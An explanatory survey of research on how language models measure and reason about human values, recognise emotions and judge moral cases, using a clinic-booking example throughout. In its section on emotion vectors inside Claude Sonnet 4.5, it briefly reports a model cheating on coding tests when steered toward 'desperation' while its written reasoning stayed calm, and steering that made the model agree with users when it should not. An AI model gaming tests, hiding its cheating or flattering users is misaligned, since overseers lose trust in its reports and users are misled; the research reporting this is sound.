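# How Reliably Language Models Reason About Human Values and the Priorities of Stakeholders

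## Human values, value priorities and what counts as distortion

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to interpret and produce language. People consult them about personal decisions and moral questions. Researchers and organisations also use them to find out what a group cares about, and sometimes to answer for people nobody has asked. Researchers often judge how reliably the models do this by comparing their output with human answers to questionnaires, some of which psychologists designed long before language models existed.

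Suppose a hospital clinic can see 100 new patients a month and receives 160 referrals. Patients who have waited longest want appointments given in order of referral, while the doctors want to see the sickest first. Patients from outlying villages want appointments on days when a bus runs. The receptionists, who have to deal with the people the clinic turns away, want a rule they can explain in a sentence. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or groups the decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. People who will fall ill next month are stakeholders too, though they are absent when the decision is made.

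The clinic could give a language model any of six tasks:

- Discuss: a receptionist, upset after a day of refusals, talks it over with the model.
- Recognise: the model reads 300 complaint letters and labels the value that each writer expresses.
- Elicit: the model interviews patients to find out what matters to them.
- Represent: the model fills in a survey as the patients who never replied would have done.
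- Weigh: the model compares two booking rules, one of which favours urgent cases at the expense of people who have already waited.
- Combine: the model turns everybody's position into a single proposal.

Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. A model can correctly label the values in a patient's letter and still misjudge how many other patients would have written the same letter. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a single user, testing separately whether a chatbot can extract a person's values from conversation, embody them in replies and explain them back. Weighing values adds a further distinction between producing a morally acceptable answer (moral performance) and producing it because of the considerations that matter morally (moral competence).

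### Values, preferences and priorities

A value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that guides a person across situations. A preference is a narrower choice of one thing over another, such as a morning appointment over an afternoon one. Yun and colleagues also separate values from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. A patient may believe that the clinic wastes appointment slots, prefer mornings and value security, and a model could get any one of these right while missing the other two.

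Preferences are an unreliable guide to the values behind them. Two patients may both insist on strict queue order, one out of respect for rules and the other out of concern for equal treatment. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2003) made this point about opinion surveys in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which sets out a values scale for the European Social Survey. Someone who picks free speech as the most important goal for society, he observed, may be tolerant and intellectually open, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. He also cited work on a popular four-item test of "materialist" values. When researchers replaced its item on fighting rising prices with one on creating jobs, the number of people who counted as materialist rose or fell substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

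A value priority is how much a person or group cares about one value relative to others. Respondents tend to use the favourable end of a rating scale for values, so knowing which values someone endorses does little to distinguish that person from others. The order in which they rank those values is more informative, because most actions serve some values and work against others. Schwartz gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity and security while sacrificing pleasure and novelty.

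### Schwartz's circle

Much of the work on models and values uses the theory Schwartz published in 1992. He derived ten basic values from three requirements every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the welfare and survival of the group. He arranged the values in a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, seeking personal success fits well with seeking power but often gets in the way of helping people who need one's time.

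The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, and the lines between values are drawn partly for convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, redrew them to give nineteen narrower values, partly because the broad categories hid important differences. A single "security" score, for example, combines concern for the security of society with concern for personal security. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared strongly about the security of society tended to see immigration as harmful, but concern for personal security did not predict that view.

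| Higher-order value | Among the original ten | Among the refined nineteen | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation | Personal |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, dominance over people, control of resources | Personal |
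| Between self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Face (protecting one's public image) | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people | Social, except personal security |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Humility | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance | Social |

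Benevolence means care for people one is close to, and universalism means care for everyone and for nature. The last column shows whether a value mainly concerns outcomes for oneself or for others and institutions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) counts all of conservation, including personal security, as social, so its "personal focus" is slightly narrower than the refined theory's.

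The evidence for the circle is broad, with some gaps. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) pooled answers from 53,472 people and found the nineteen values in exactly the predicted order. The fit was looser within individual groups, and in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines one of the circle's two dimensions clearly failed to match. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that validation in Chinese samples has also given inconsistent results.

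### How the questionnaire works, and why researchers centre the scores

The standard instrument for measuring the nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, and rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A portrait for hedonism might read "It is important to her to have a good time." The questionnaire never uses the word "value," which suits people who have never put their values into words. Four options express similarity and two express dissimilarity. People tend to think it desirable to care about values, so their answers cluster on the similar side, where the scale needs finer steps.

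To score it, a researcher averages the three ratings for each value and then subtracts the person's average over all 57 items:

centred score = average rating for the value − average rating for all items

Suppose Ana and Ben both rate benevolence at 5. Ana rates nearly every value highly, with an overall average of 5.3, so her centred score for benevolence is 5 − 5.3 = −0.3. Ben's overall average is 4.1, so his centred score is 5 − 4.1 = +0.9. Relative to their other values, benevolence matters more to Ben than to Ana. A model that reported only the two 5s would get the ratings right but mislead anyone who wanted to know what Ana or Ben would give up for someone close to them.

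The argument for centring is that people use rating scales differently. Rahman and colleagues say that someone who rates every item 5 has expressed the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) argue against treating a person's average rating as noise. Someone who rates everything low may care less about guiding principles in general, which could help predict something like a sense of meaning in life. They also show that centring changes results. In a set of studies they discuss, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.57 with centred scores and −0.25 with raw ones. Each person's centred scores must average zero, so a rise in one lowers others even if the person's feelings about those have not changed.

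Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies centring for some analyses and rules it out for others. When comparing a model with people, it is sensible to report both centred and uncentred scores, because centred scores show whether the model has the priorities right and uncentred scores show whether it rates everything too highly. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, a study of human behaviour, repeats its tests on uncentred scores as a precaution.

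The nineteen scores also differ in reliability. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured how well the three items for each value agree, using a coefficient with a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.70 for the nineteen values and 0.84 for the four higher-order values. Humility averaged 0.47 and reached the usual minimum of 0.60 in only 4 of the 49 groups. If a model appears to misjudge how much someone values humility, part of the error may come from the questionnaire.

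### Five ways to get people's priorities wrong

Distortion means a systematic difference between the priorities people hold and the priorities a model reports or acts on for them. A single wrong answer does not count as distortion. Five forms recur, and each has a simple measure.

Error in the mean is the plainest:

mean error = model's average − people's average

If patients rate the importance of seeing the same doctor each time at 4.2 on average and the model puts it at 5.0, the error is +0.8. Researchers often divide this error by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, so that they can compare different questions. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System Trust* (2025) tested digital twins, which are models given data about a person and asked to answer as that person would. On two items, the twins expressed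 much less distrust of the health system than people did, by 1.44 and 1.38 standard deviations.

A model can also get the average right and the spread wrong:

variance ratio = variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means the spread is the same. A ratio well below 1 is a sign of flattening, which means showing the members of a group as more alike than they are. Several studies of simulated respondents have found flattening.

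Omission of a view is easy to miss, because neither an average nor a variance need reveal it:

omitted share = total share of people whose view never appears in the model's output

Suppose 45% of a clinic's patients favour queue order, 40% favour urgency and 15% want slots that fit the bus timetable. If a model simulates the patients as 60% for queue order and 40% for urgency, its omitted share is 15%. The clinic probably most needed to hear about the omitted patients, because no other group will mention the bus timetable.

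False certainty can concern a single person or a whole group. For individuals, the measure compares how sure the model is with how often it is right:

false certainty = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

A model that reports 90% confidence but is right about only 60% of patients is overconfident by 30 percentage points. For a group, we can measure overconfidence by comparing the share the model gives to the most popular answer with the share of people who chose it. Asking a model to reason first may make it more overconfident. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of consumer surveys, found that explicit reasoning narrowed the range of answers, apparently because the model committed to one justification.

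The remaining form of distortion happens to the person. An interview can change the priorities it is supposed to record, and to detect that a researcher needs a comparison group:

change in the person = (after − before) with the model − (after − before) in the comparison group

Rahman and colleagues used this design with 200 adults in the United States. Participants wrote advice on a different real dilemma in each of three rounds and completed a third of the PVQ-RR after each one. In the middle round, 150 of them first talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers had instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.37 to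 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost vanished by the next round. This suggests that the influence doesn't last, but it could still distort a measurement of a patient's priorities taken straight after a chat.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and it ignores both their level and their spread. Suppose four patients rate the importance of a short wait at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for them. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model's average is 4.75 and the patients' is 3.5, so the model is 1.25 points too high on average. The variance of its predictions is 0.3125, a quarter of the 1.25 for the patients' ratings. Because the model predicts 4 for the patient who answered 2, its predictions don't show that one patient hardly minds waiting.

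If the same numbers were one patient's ratings of four values, centring would remove the 1.25-point shift, but the gaps between values would still be half their true size. The model would therefore understate how much this patient would sacrifice for the top value.

Predictions can also match the mean and variance exactly and still be wrong for every patient, as they would have been if the model had predicted 5, 4, 3 and 2. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores simulated surveys separately on the relations between predictors and outcomes, the overall distribution of answers, and accuracy for individuals.

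People differ a great deal in their values, but *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that the average priorities of most societies fall in a similar order. In the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch compared, the median centred score was +0.79 for caring and −1.40 for dominance over people. A model that gave this standard ranking for every country would correlate well with most of them without using any information specific to each country. A test therefore needs to measure how much a model improves on a generic answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) makes such a comparison and reports that twins built from rich personal data were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the data.

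Even measures that compare whole distributions can disagree. Suppose 90% of people choose option A, 9% choose B and 1% choose C, while the model chooses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. A score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is about 0.97 out of 1. A score based on the chi-square divergence, which squares the difference for each option and divides it by the share of people who chose that option, is about 0.55, almost entirely because of option C. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) reports this pattern in real data, with models that look well aligned with human experts on the first measure and poorly aligned on the second.

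All these comparisons look at one question at a time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also checks how answers to different questions are related. Older models, including LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5, could agree closely with people on average even though the relationships between their answers differed from those in human answers.

### The limits of the human yardstick

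Every measure above treats people's own answers as the truth, but those answers are imperfect. Schwartz acknowledged the concern that people claim values they do not act on. He cited studies linking self-reported priorities to voting, choice of occupation and environmental behaviour, and evidence from Finland and Israel that the wish to look good does not explain the ratings. This supports using the questionnaires, though links found across many people still leave much room for error about any one person.

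People also answer the same question differently over time, so some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* cites an earlier study of more than 1,000 people that reached 85% on this relative scale. Raw accuracy is lower than the relative score. For example, if people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a model that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

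The PVQ-RR deliberately leaves out any setting, and Schwartz (2021) notes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that a person's priorities at work or in the family may differ from their general ones. A nurse's answers at home may not reliably show what the same nurse wants from a booking rule. Schwartz and Cieciuch also warn against comparing average scores between cultural groups, because their data did not meet the statistical condition for it. Comparing the order of priorities is safer.

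There may be no correct answer against which to judge how a model weighs and combines values. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. The scenarios are deliberately generic, on the grounds that it would be unrealistic to write cases in which one balance is objectively right. Such a test can show what a model prioritises when nobody has told it what to favour, but not whether those priorities are correct. Similarly, the clinic can check a model's account of what the villagers want by asking them, but no survey can establish how many of the 100 appointments they should get.

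## Understanding and discussing emotions

Suppose the clinic's receptionist tells a model that she turned away thirty people today and that she is fine. To reply well, the model has to name what she feels even though she denies it, work out why she feels that way and what would make it worse, and then write something that helps. Tests of emotional intelligence cover naming, explaining and responding to emotions. They do not measure whether the model feels anything, as a colleague helping her probably would. They also do not measure knowledge of values, although a person's feelings often give clues to what that person cares about.

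### Multiple-choice tests

Psychologists often test emotional intelligence with short stories and a fixed set of answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on five such tests. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, many of them students, in the tests' original validation studies.

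| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion a situation most likely causes, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | The pair of emotions that best fits a longer story | 85% | 67% |
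| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Two thoughts to have when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What to do about a colleague or client who is upset | 75% | 45% |

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to pick relief from a list that also includes joy, hope, regret and sadness. Questions that people found easy tended to be easier for the models too (a correlation of 0.46).

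This result differs from the earlier one on EmoBench, a 2024 test by Sabour and colleagues, where models fell well short of people. Models had to identify emotions and their causes in hand-written scenarios and choose the best way to handle a dilemma. The two studies used different questions and models, so the contrast does not show how much any one model improved.

The 25-point lead probably overstates how much more the models know. On the Regulation test, people pick the two thoughts out of four that best reflect what they would think. Two of the options are healthy, such as accepting the situation, and two are unhealthy, such as blaming oneself. A score of 56% looks low when random answers would average 50%, but someone who knows that self-blame is unhelpful and honestly reports doing it anyway loses marks. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task differently, as choosing the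 correct option. On the Management test, people also report what they would most likely do.

On the remaining three tests, where the task is to find the best answer, the models still clearly outscored people, averaging about 80% compared with about 60%. However, the questions from those tests are available online, so some may have been in the models' training data.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with 105 scenarios in total. Raters found that 88% of the new scenarios were not highly similar to any original. The 467 people who took both versions of a test averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, a difference small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equal difficulty.

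That average combines large errors in opposite directions. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the emotion management test, compared with 69% on the original, so scores on the new version hardly separated good test-takers from average ones. They scored 47% on its version of the Blends test, compared with 68% on the original. The items in the new emotion understanding test were barely consistent as a measure of one ability (a reliability of 0.11, where 1 is the maximum, against 0.41 for the original). ChatGPT-4 could draft plausible questions about emotions, but a researcher would still need to try them out on people before using them.

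### Hidden emotions and open conversation

Picking the best of five replies is easier than composing one. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on both kinds of task. Its test, FACET, has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. Language models drafted the items, then a team of psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote them, filtered them and checked the answers.

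Three hundred of the items have a fixed answer. In the perception tasks, the model reads about someone who expresses an emotion openly or hides it, and picks that emotion from a list of 62. In the cognition tasks, it predicts an emotion from a situation, chooses a response to a social dilemma or rates suicide risk from 1 to 5. It gets credit only for matching the experts' answer exactly.

In the dialogue tasks, the models reply to messages from distressed users. A language model, called the LLM judge, compares the replies two at a time. The researchers then convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A higher rating means that a model did better against the other eight, but there is no passing score.

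| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Dialogue rating, Chinese | Dialogue rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1088 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 975 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1054 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1252 | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1214 | 1263 |
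| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 997 | 1150 |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.94% to 57.60% in Chinese and from 60.28% to 31.94% in English. No model exceeded 38.33% on hidden emotions in English.

Models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the reply as grievance, while the experts chose aversion or dissatisfaction. If a clinic misread a complaint letter in the same way, it might send sympathy to a patient who wanted an explanation.

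The models differed most in how well they rated suicide risk. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same risk level as the experts in 77% of cases and GLM-4.5 in 34%. Most models erred towards caution when the signals conflicted. For instance, several gave a raised risk level to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

In dialogue, GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English despite its high accuracy. Excluding draws, it won only 1.43% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2. Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy and dialogue results is about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so accuracy did little to predict which model would write the better reply.

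One Chinese test message comes from a woman who cooked an anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply identified the contrast that made the evening so painful. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

The ranking depends heavily on what the judge rewards. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge because they prioritized naturalness, on which it agreed better with three human experts, although GPT-5 agreed with them slightly better overall (0.665 against 0.641, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also instructed the judge to mark down English replies over 300 words. Both choices count against a model that writes long, structured advice.

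Gemini judged the replies and was also one of the nine models being judged. It was not told which model wrote each reply, and it ranked its own replies third in Chinese and seventh in English, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them.

GPT-5's overall rank also obscures its second place among the nine models at helping the user manage an emotion in English. It came last or nearly last on naturalness and on matching the user's tone. A receptionist might prefer Kimi K2 if she wants comfort, but perhaps not if she wants to know what to say to tomorrow's callers. The study doesn't show which reply would have helped her more, because no distressed user rated the replies and each conversation lasted a single turn.

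### Why both results can be right

FACET doesn't show whether the models do worse than people. Experts supplied the answers and helped to choose the judge, but Lv and colleagues report no scores for people taking the test. A score of 38% on hidden emotions could be below or above what most people would achieve.

The scoring also makes percentages on the two sets of tests hard to compare. A random guess among five emotions is right 20% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a guess at a single emotion from 62 labels. The longer list also includes similar emotions, such as annoyance, irritability, dissatisfaction and aversion, so a model or a person could understand the situation well and still pick the wrong word.

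The two studies therefore support different claims, and both could be true of the same model. The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested beat ordinary test-takers at choosing answers that fit psychological theory or expert opinion. The newer models in FACET often disagreed with experts about the exact emotion, especially when the speaker was hiding it. The models that most often agreed with the experts did not write the best-rated replies.

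Some of the "correct" answers also involve moral judgement. In one FACET dilemma, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously but doesn't know what the couple have agreed. The bride, who is also a friend, asks whether he has noticed anything. The experts would have him advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. A best man who put more weight on honesty might tell her what he saw, and one who put more on loyalty or privacy might suggest that she ask the groom. FACET marks both answers as wrong, though someone could choose either while understanding what the bride feels.

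Both studies scored models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released successors, which may well score higher. A clinic choosing one of these would still need to test its replies separately from its ability to label emotions.

### Gender and culture

A model could score well overall and still interpret the same behaviour differently depending on who is involved, as people do. In a 1976 experiment, observers tended to call a baby's reaction anger when they believed the baby was a boy and fear when they believed it was a girl.

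Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and LLaMA 3.3. They took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and added a copy of each with the gender swapped. The models chose from 26 emotions, and the researchers compared how often they chose each one for men and for women.

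The results give little support for the researchers' conclusion that most of the models were biased on at least one emotion. Three of the six models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA) showed no significant difference on any emotion. Across all six, only 4 of 155 comparisons were significant, fewer than the roughly 8 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

The method could also have missed some bias, because it compares totals. If a model changed "anger" to "fear" for a woman in one description and did the reverse in another, the two changes would cancel out. Herbert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues that did find gender stereotypes when models had to assign an emotion to a person of a given gender in a given situation.

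The clearest gender difference appeared after an attempt to remove bias. The researchers gave Mistral 7B, a small model, two example descriptions that differed only in gender and had identical emotion labels. With these examples, the model's labels for 5 of the 26 emotions differed significantly between men and women, compared with 1 before. Telling the model to disregard gender bias made little difference. Such an instruction may not help, so its effect is worth checking.

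Evidence on culture is more indirect. All nine models in FACET were more accurate in Chinese than in English, and for GPT-5 the gap on hidden emotions was almost 26 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily mean the models understand Chinese speakers better, because the researchers chose the 62 emotion labels partly for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese. They checked the translations by translating them back, but even a faithful translation can describe a situation that English speakers would handle differently.

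The dialogue rankings changed between languages too. Doubao ranked first in Chinese and fifth in English, while DeepSeek R1 ranked fourth in Chinese and second in English. Schlegel and colleagues used tests from Australia and Switzerland, and they warn that a response counted as correct there may not be appropriate elsewhere. A clinic whose patients speak several languages would have to check a model in each language.

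### Emotion concepts inside a model

Test scores can't show whether a model has a general concept of, say, fear or has only learned which words tend to appear together. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, investigated this by examining the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe the method, which had five main steps:

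1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had the model write short stories about a character feeling each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these over each story, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
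4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a list of numbers, called a vector, that captures what is distinctive about the stories for that emotion.
5. They removed confounds, meaning patterns that had nothing to do with emotion. To find them, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, identified the main ways in which those varied, and took these out of the emotion vectors.

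In short:

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all emotions, with the patterns from neutral text removed

To test whether the vectors respond to meaning, the researchers wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning and who does not know what to do with its things. The vector for the implied emotion was generally the most active.

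A stricter test changed only one number in the prompt, the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's activation rose along the "afraid" vector and fell along the "calm" vector. In another version, the user felt great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and wanted more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user sounded happy in both cases. The model was evidently combining the number with learned information about the drug.

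These tests show that the vectors accompany emotional situations, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, the researchers used steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it ran and observing what changed. They first had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. They then steered the model as it read half of the activities and kept the other half as a comparison. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

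Steering also changed how the model treated users. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. It encouraged the user to see the paintings as a gift when the "loving" vector was added, and rejected the belief more bluntly when that vector was subtracted. More generally, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree with users when it should not, and subtracting them made it harsher.

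An emotionally supportive reply can be warm and suit the user's mood while confirming something false. Of the five dialogue scores in FACET, only the one for managing emotions explicitly rewards a reply that questions a mistaken belief.

A model's tone may not reflect its internal state. In one experiment, a model had to write code for tests it could not pass without cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector made it much more likely to cheat, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm as it did so.

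The results are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has abstract emotion concepts that apply across many situations and affect its output. However, the results come from one model, studied by its own developer. Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors reflect what it associates with each emotion, which may differ from what people in a particular culture mean by the word. The researchers also didn't measure how accurately the model recognizes emotions in real users, and a model can have a concept of resentment but fail to notice when someone is resentful.

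The vectors also differ from human moods in that they mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. The same vectors represent emotions for the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that continuously tracked one speaker's emotional state. They trained a classifier that did well on their own dialogues, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content. They do not rule out that such a state exists in a form their methods missed. The model can also use earlier text, so it may not need such a state to keep a consistent tone.

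Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says of the findings that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". It uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on the model's internal emotion concepts. A system could have functional emotions whether or not it experiences anything. Asking the model would not settle the question, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings and could give the same answer in either case.

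## Reasoning about moral concepts and cases

Knowing that a caller feels ashamed does not tell the clinic how to treat her. Suppose Mrs Hale phones to cancel an appointment for the third time, and the clinic takes patients off its list after three cancellations. While apologising, she mentions that her neighbour's roof is leaking, that the Thursday bus has stopped running and that she now takes two of her white tablets because one no longer works. The receptionist types up the call and asks a model what to do. Answering well involves five steps:

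1. Notice the relevant facts. The bus and the tablets matter, and the roof does not.
2. Turn the facts into considerations. Mrs Hale did not cancel out of carelessness, so removing her would be unfair, and a longer wait could harm her.
3. Weigh the considerations. Other patients are waiting too, and they can reasonably expect the clinic to apply its rule to everyone.
4. Reach a recommendation that fits. The clinic might keep her place, offer her a day when a bus runs and have a nurse ring about the tablets today.
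5. See what is missing. Nobody has asked which tablets she takes.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A model could produce the recommendation in step 4 without relying on the first three steps. It may instead be repeating a pattern in its training text, where apologetic people tend to receive lenient answers. Its advice about Mrs Hale would then be acceptable (moral performance), but it would not be evidence of moral competence, because the model would not have based it on the bus or the tablets. The clinic could detect this if the model recommended the same leniency for an equally apologetic patient who had cancelled three times to play golf.

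Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities wrote about this distinction in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes three obstacles to testing for competence.

Models can answer moral questions well by imitation, because they have learned from text that includes the standard test questions and commentary on them, and they are good at guessing which answer people want. Haas and colleagues therefore call for unfamiliar questions designed to catch a model that is guessing. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. They also recommend asking each question in several wordings and formats, because small changes in either can reverse a model's answer.

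Another obstacle is that moral relevance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but few people object if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The proposed remedy is to write test questions in which both morally relevant and irrelevant details can be changed. If the Thursday bus were still running, a competent model should reconsider its advice about Mrs Hale, but repairs to the neighbour's roof should not affect that advice. The clinic mostly needs a model that responds to the right facts, and a model that passed many such tests would be doing so, even if it might still be imitating.

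The last obstacle, pluralism, is harder to overcome with better questions. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key will be wrong for some of them. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop culturally specific tests. May does not believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

### When nobody highlights what matters

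When a receptionist types "she can't get here because the bus was cancelled", she does the first step for the model by picking out a morally relevant fact. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that the vast majority also relied on cases that highlight the morally relevant features.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain how written cases highlight the details that matter. The writer leaves out background clutter, describes what remains with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends with a forced choice. Readers also assume that any detail the writer included must matter.

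To test models without this help, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The first used 12 cases from published collections. The second used 12 new cases, which had less loaded language and scattered the relevant features among irrelevant details. Models and members of the public answered the same five questions about each case: which features matter, how much they matter, why they matter, what overall conclusion follows and what else they would need to know. In each experiment, almost 600 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each question.

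The researchers turned these choices into a strength for each model and for the human answers, using a standard formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

The table lists the models that differed significantly from the public.

| Dimension | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
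| Weighting them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
| Identifying missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The differences were modest. By the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat a human answer at identifying relevant features about 53% of the time on the published cases (a strength of +0.14 relative to the public) and 41% of the time on the new ones (−0.35). Raters also often disagreed, with an average of 72 to 73% siding with the majority, compared with about 64% if eight people had chosen at random.

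The drop is consistent with models struggling to notice what matters, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The cases and the members of the public who answered them were new, and most raters lived in Britain instead of North America. A cleaner test would give the same case to the same models with and without the highlighting. The human answers also had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case but used each model's first attempt. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases and was one of the three models that did not fall below the public on any dimension.

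In the second experiment, answers by professional philosophers scored no higher than those of the public on any dimension. Perhaps ordinary people reason about everyday dilemmas as well as philosophers do. The raters, who were not philosophers, may also have failed to recognise or value what philosophical training adds.

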